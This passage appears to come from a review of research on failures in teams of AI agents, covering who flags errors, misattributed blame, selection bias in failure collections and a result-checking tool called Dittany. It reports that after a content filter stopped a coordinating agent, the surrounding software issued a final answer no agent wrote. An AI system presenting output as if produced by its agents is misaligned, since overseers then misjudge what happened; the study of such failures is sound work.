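Wang and colleagues also recorded which agent or tool flagged a problem, which happened in 29 of the 95 runs. The agent that had made the mistake or the agent coordinating the team flagged it in 17 of these runs, a tool or an agent assigned to check results did so in nine, and another agent on the team did so in only three. The teams often responded by changing their next step while keeping the false belief behind the problem, and no response fully removed the original error.

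Records can also lead people to blame the wrong agent. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the collection blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these 25 failures. In games, by contrast, experimenters know when a teammate has crashed because they cause the crash themselves.

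### What these records cannot show

Collections of failures can't show how often teams fail or how often agents overlook evidence. If 1,000 runs contain both a mistake and the evidence needed to correct it, and agents correct the mistake and succeed in 900 of them, a collection of the other 100 will show agents ignoring the evidence every time, even though they used it in most runs. UnCoBench avoids this problem because it includes both successes and failures and has a reliable version of every task.

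The sample of 95 runs was not random either, and a Claude model did the annotation. It placed the start of the failure within one step of the human label in 59 per cent of the runs that could be compared. This is only a rough check, because the model and human labels were for slightly different questions. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker could have caught the fault in 74 per cent of runs, but they didn't rerun the tasks with one to test this.

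*Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests a related remedy, software that checks results before later agents use them. It keeps the results that pass and has agents repair faulty results or add missing ones. Across 30 applications and 9,000 tasks, the software raised accuracy from 58.0 to 84.8 per cent and processed about 18 per cent more text. Because it combines checking with repair, we can't tell from the overall gain how much checking alone contributed.

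The software also checks results in combination. In one example, agents planning a family trip with a budget of $3,000 chose lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Each choice was valid separately, but together they cost $600 too much.
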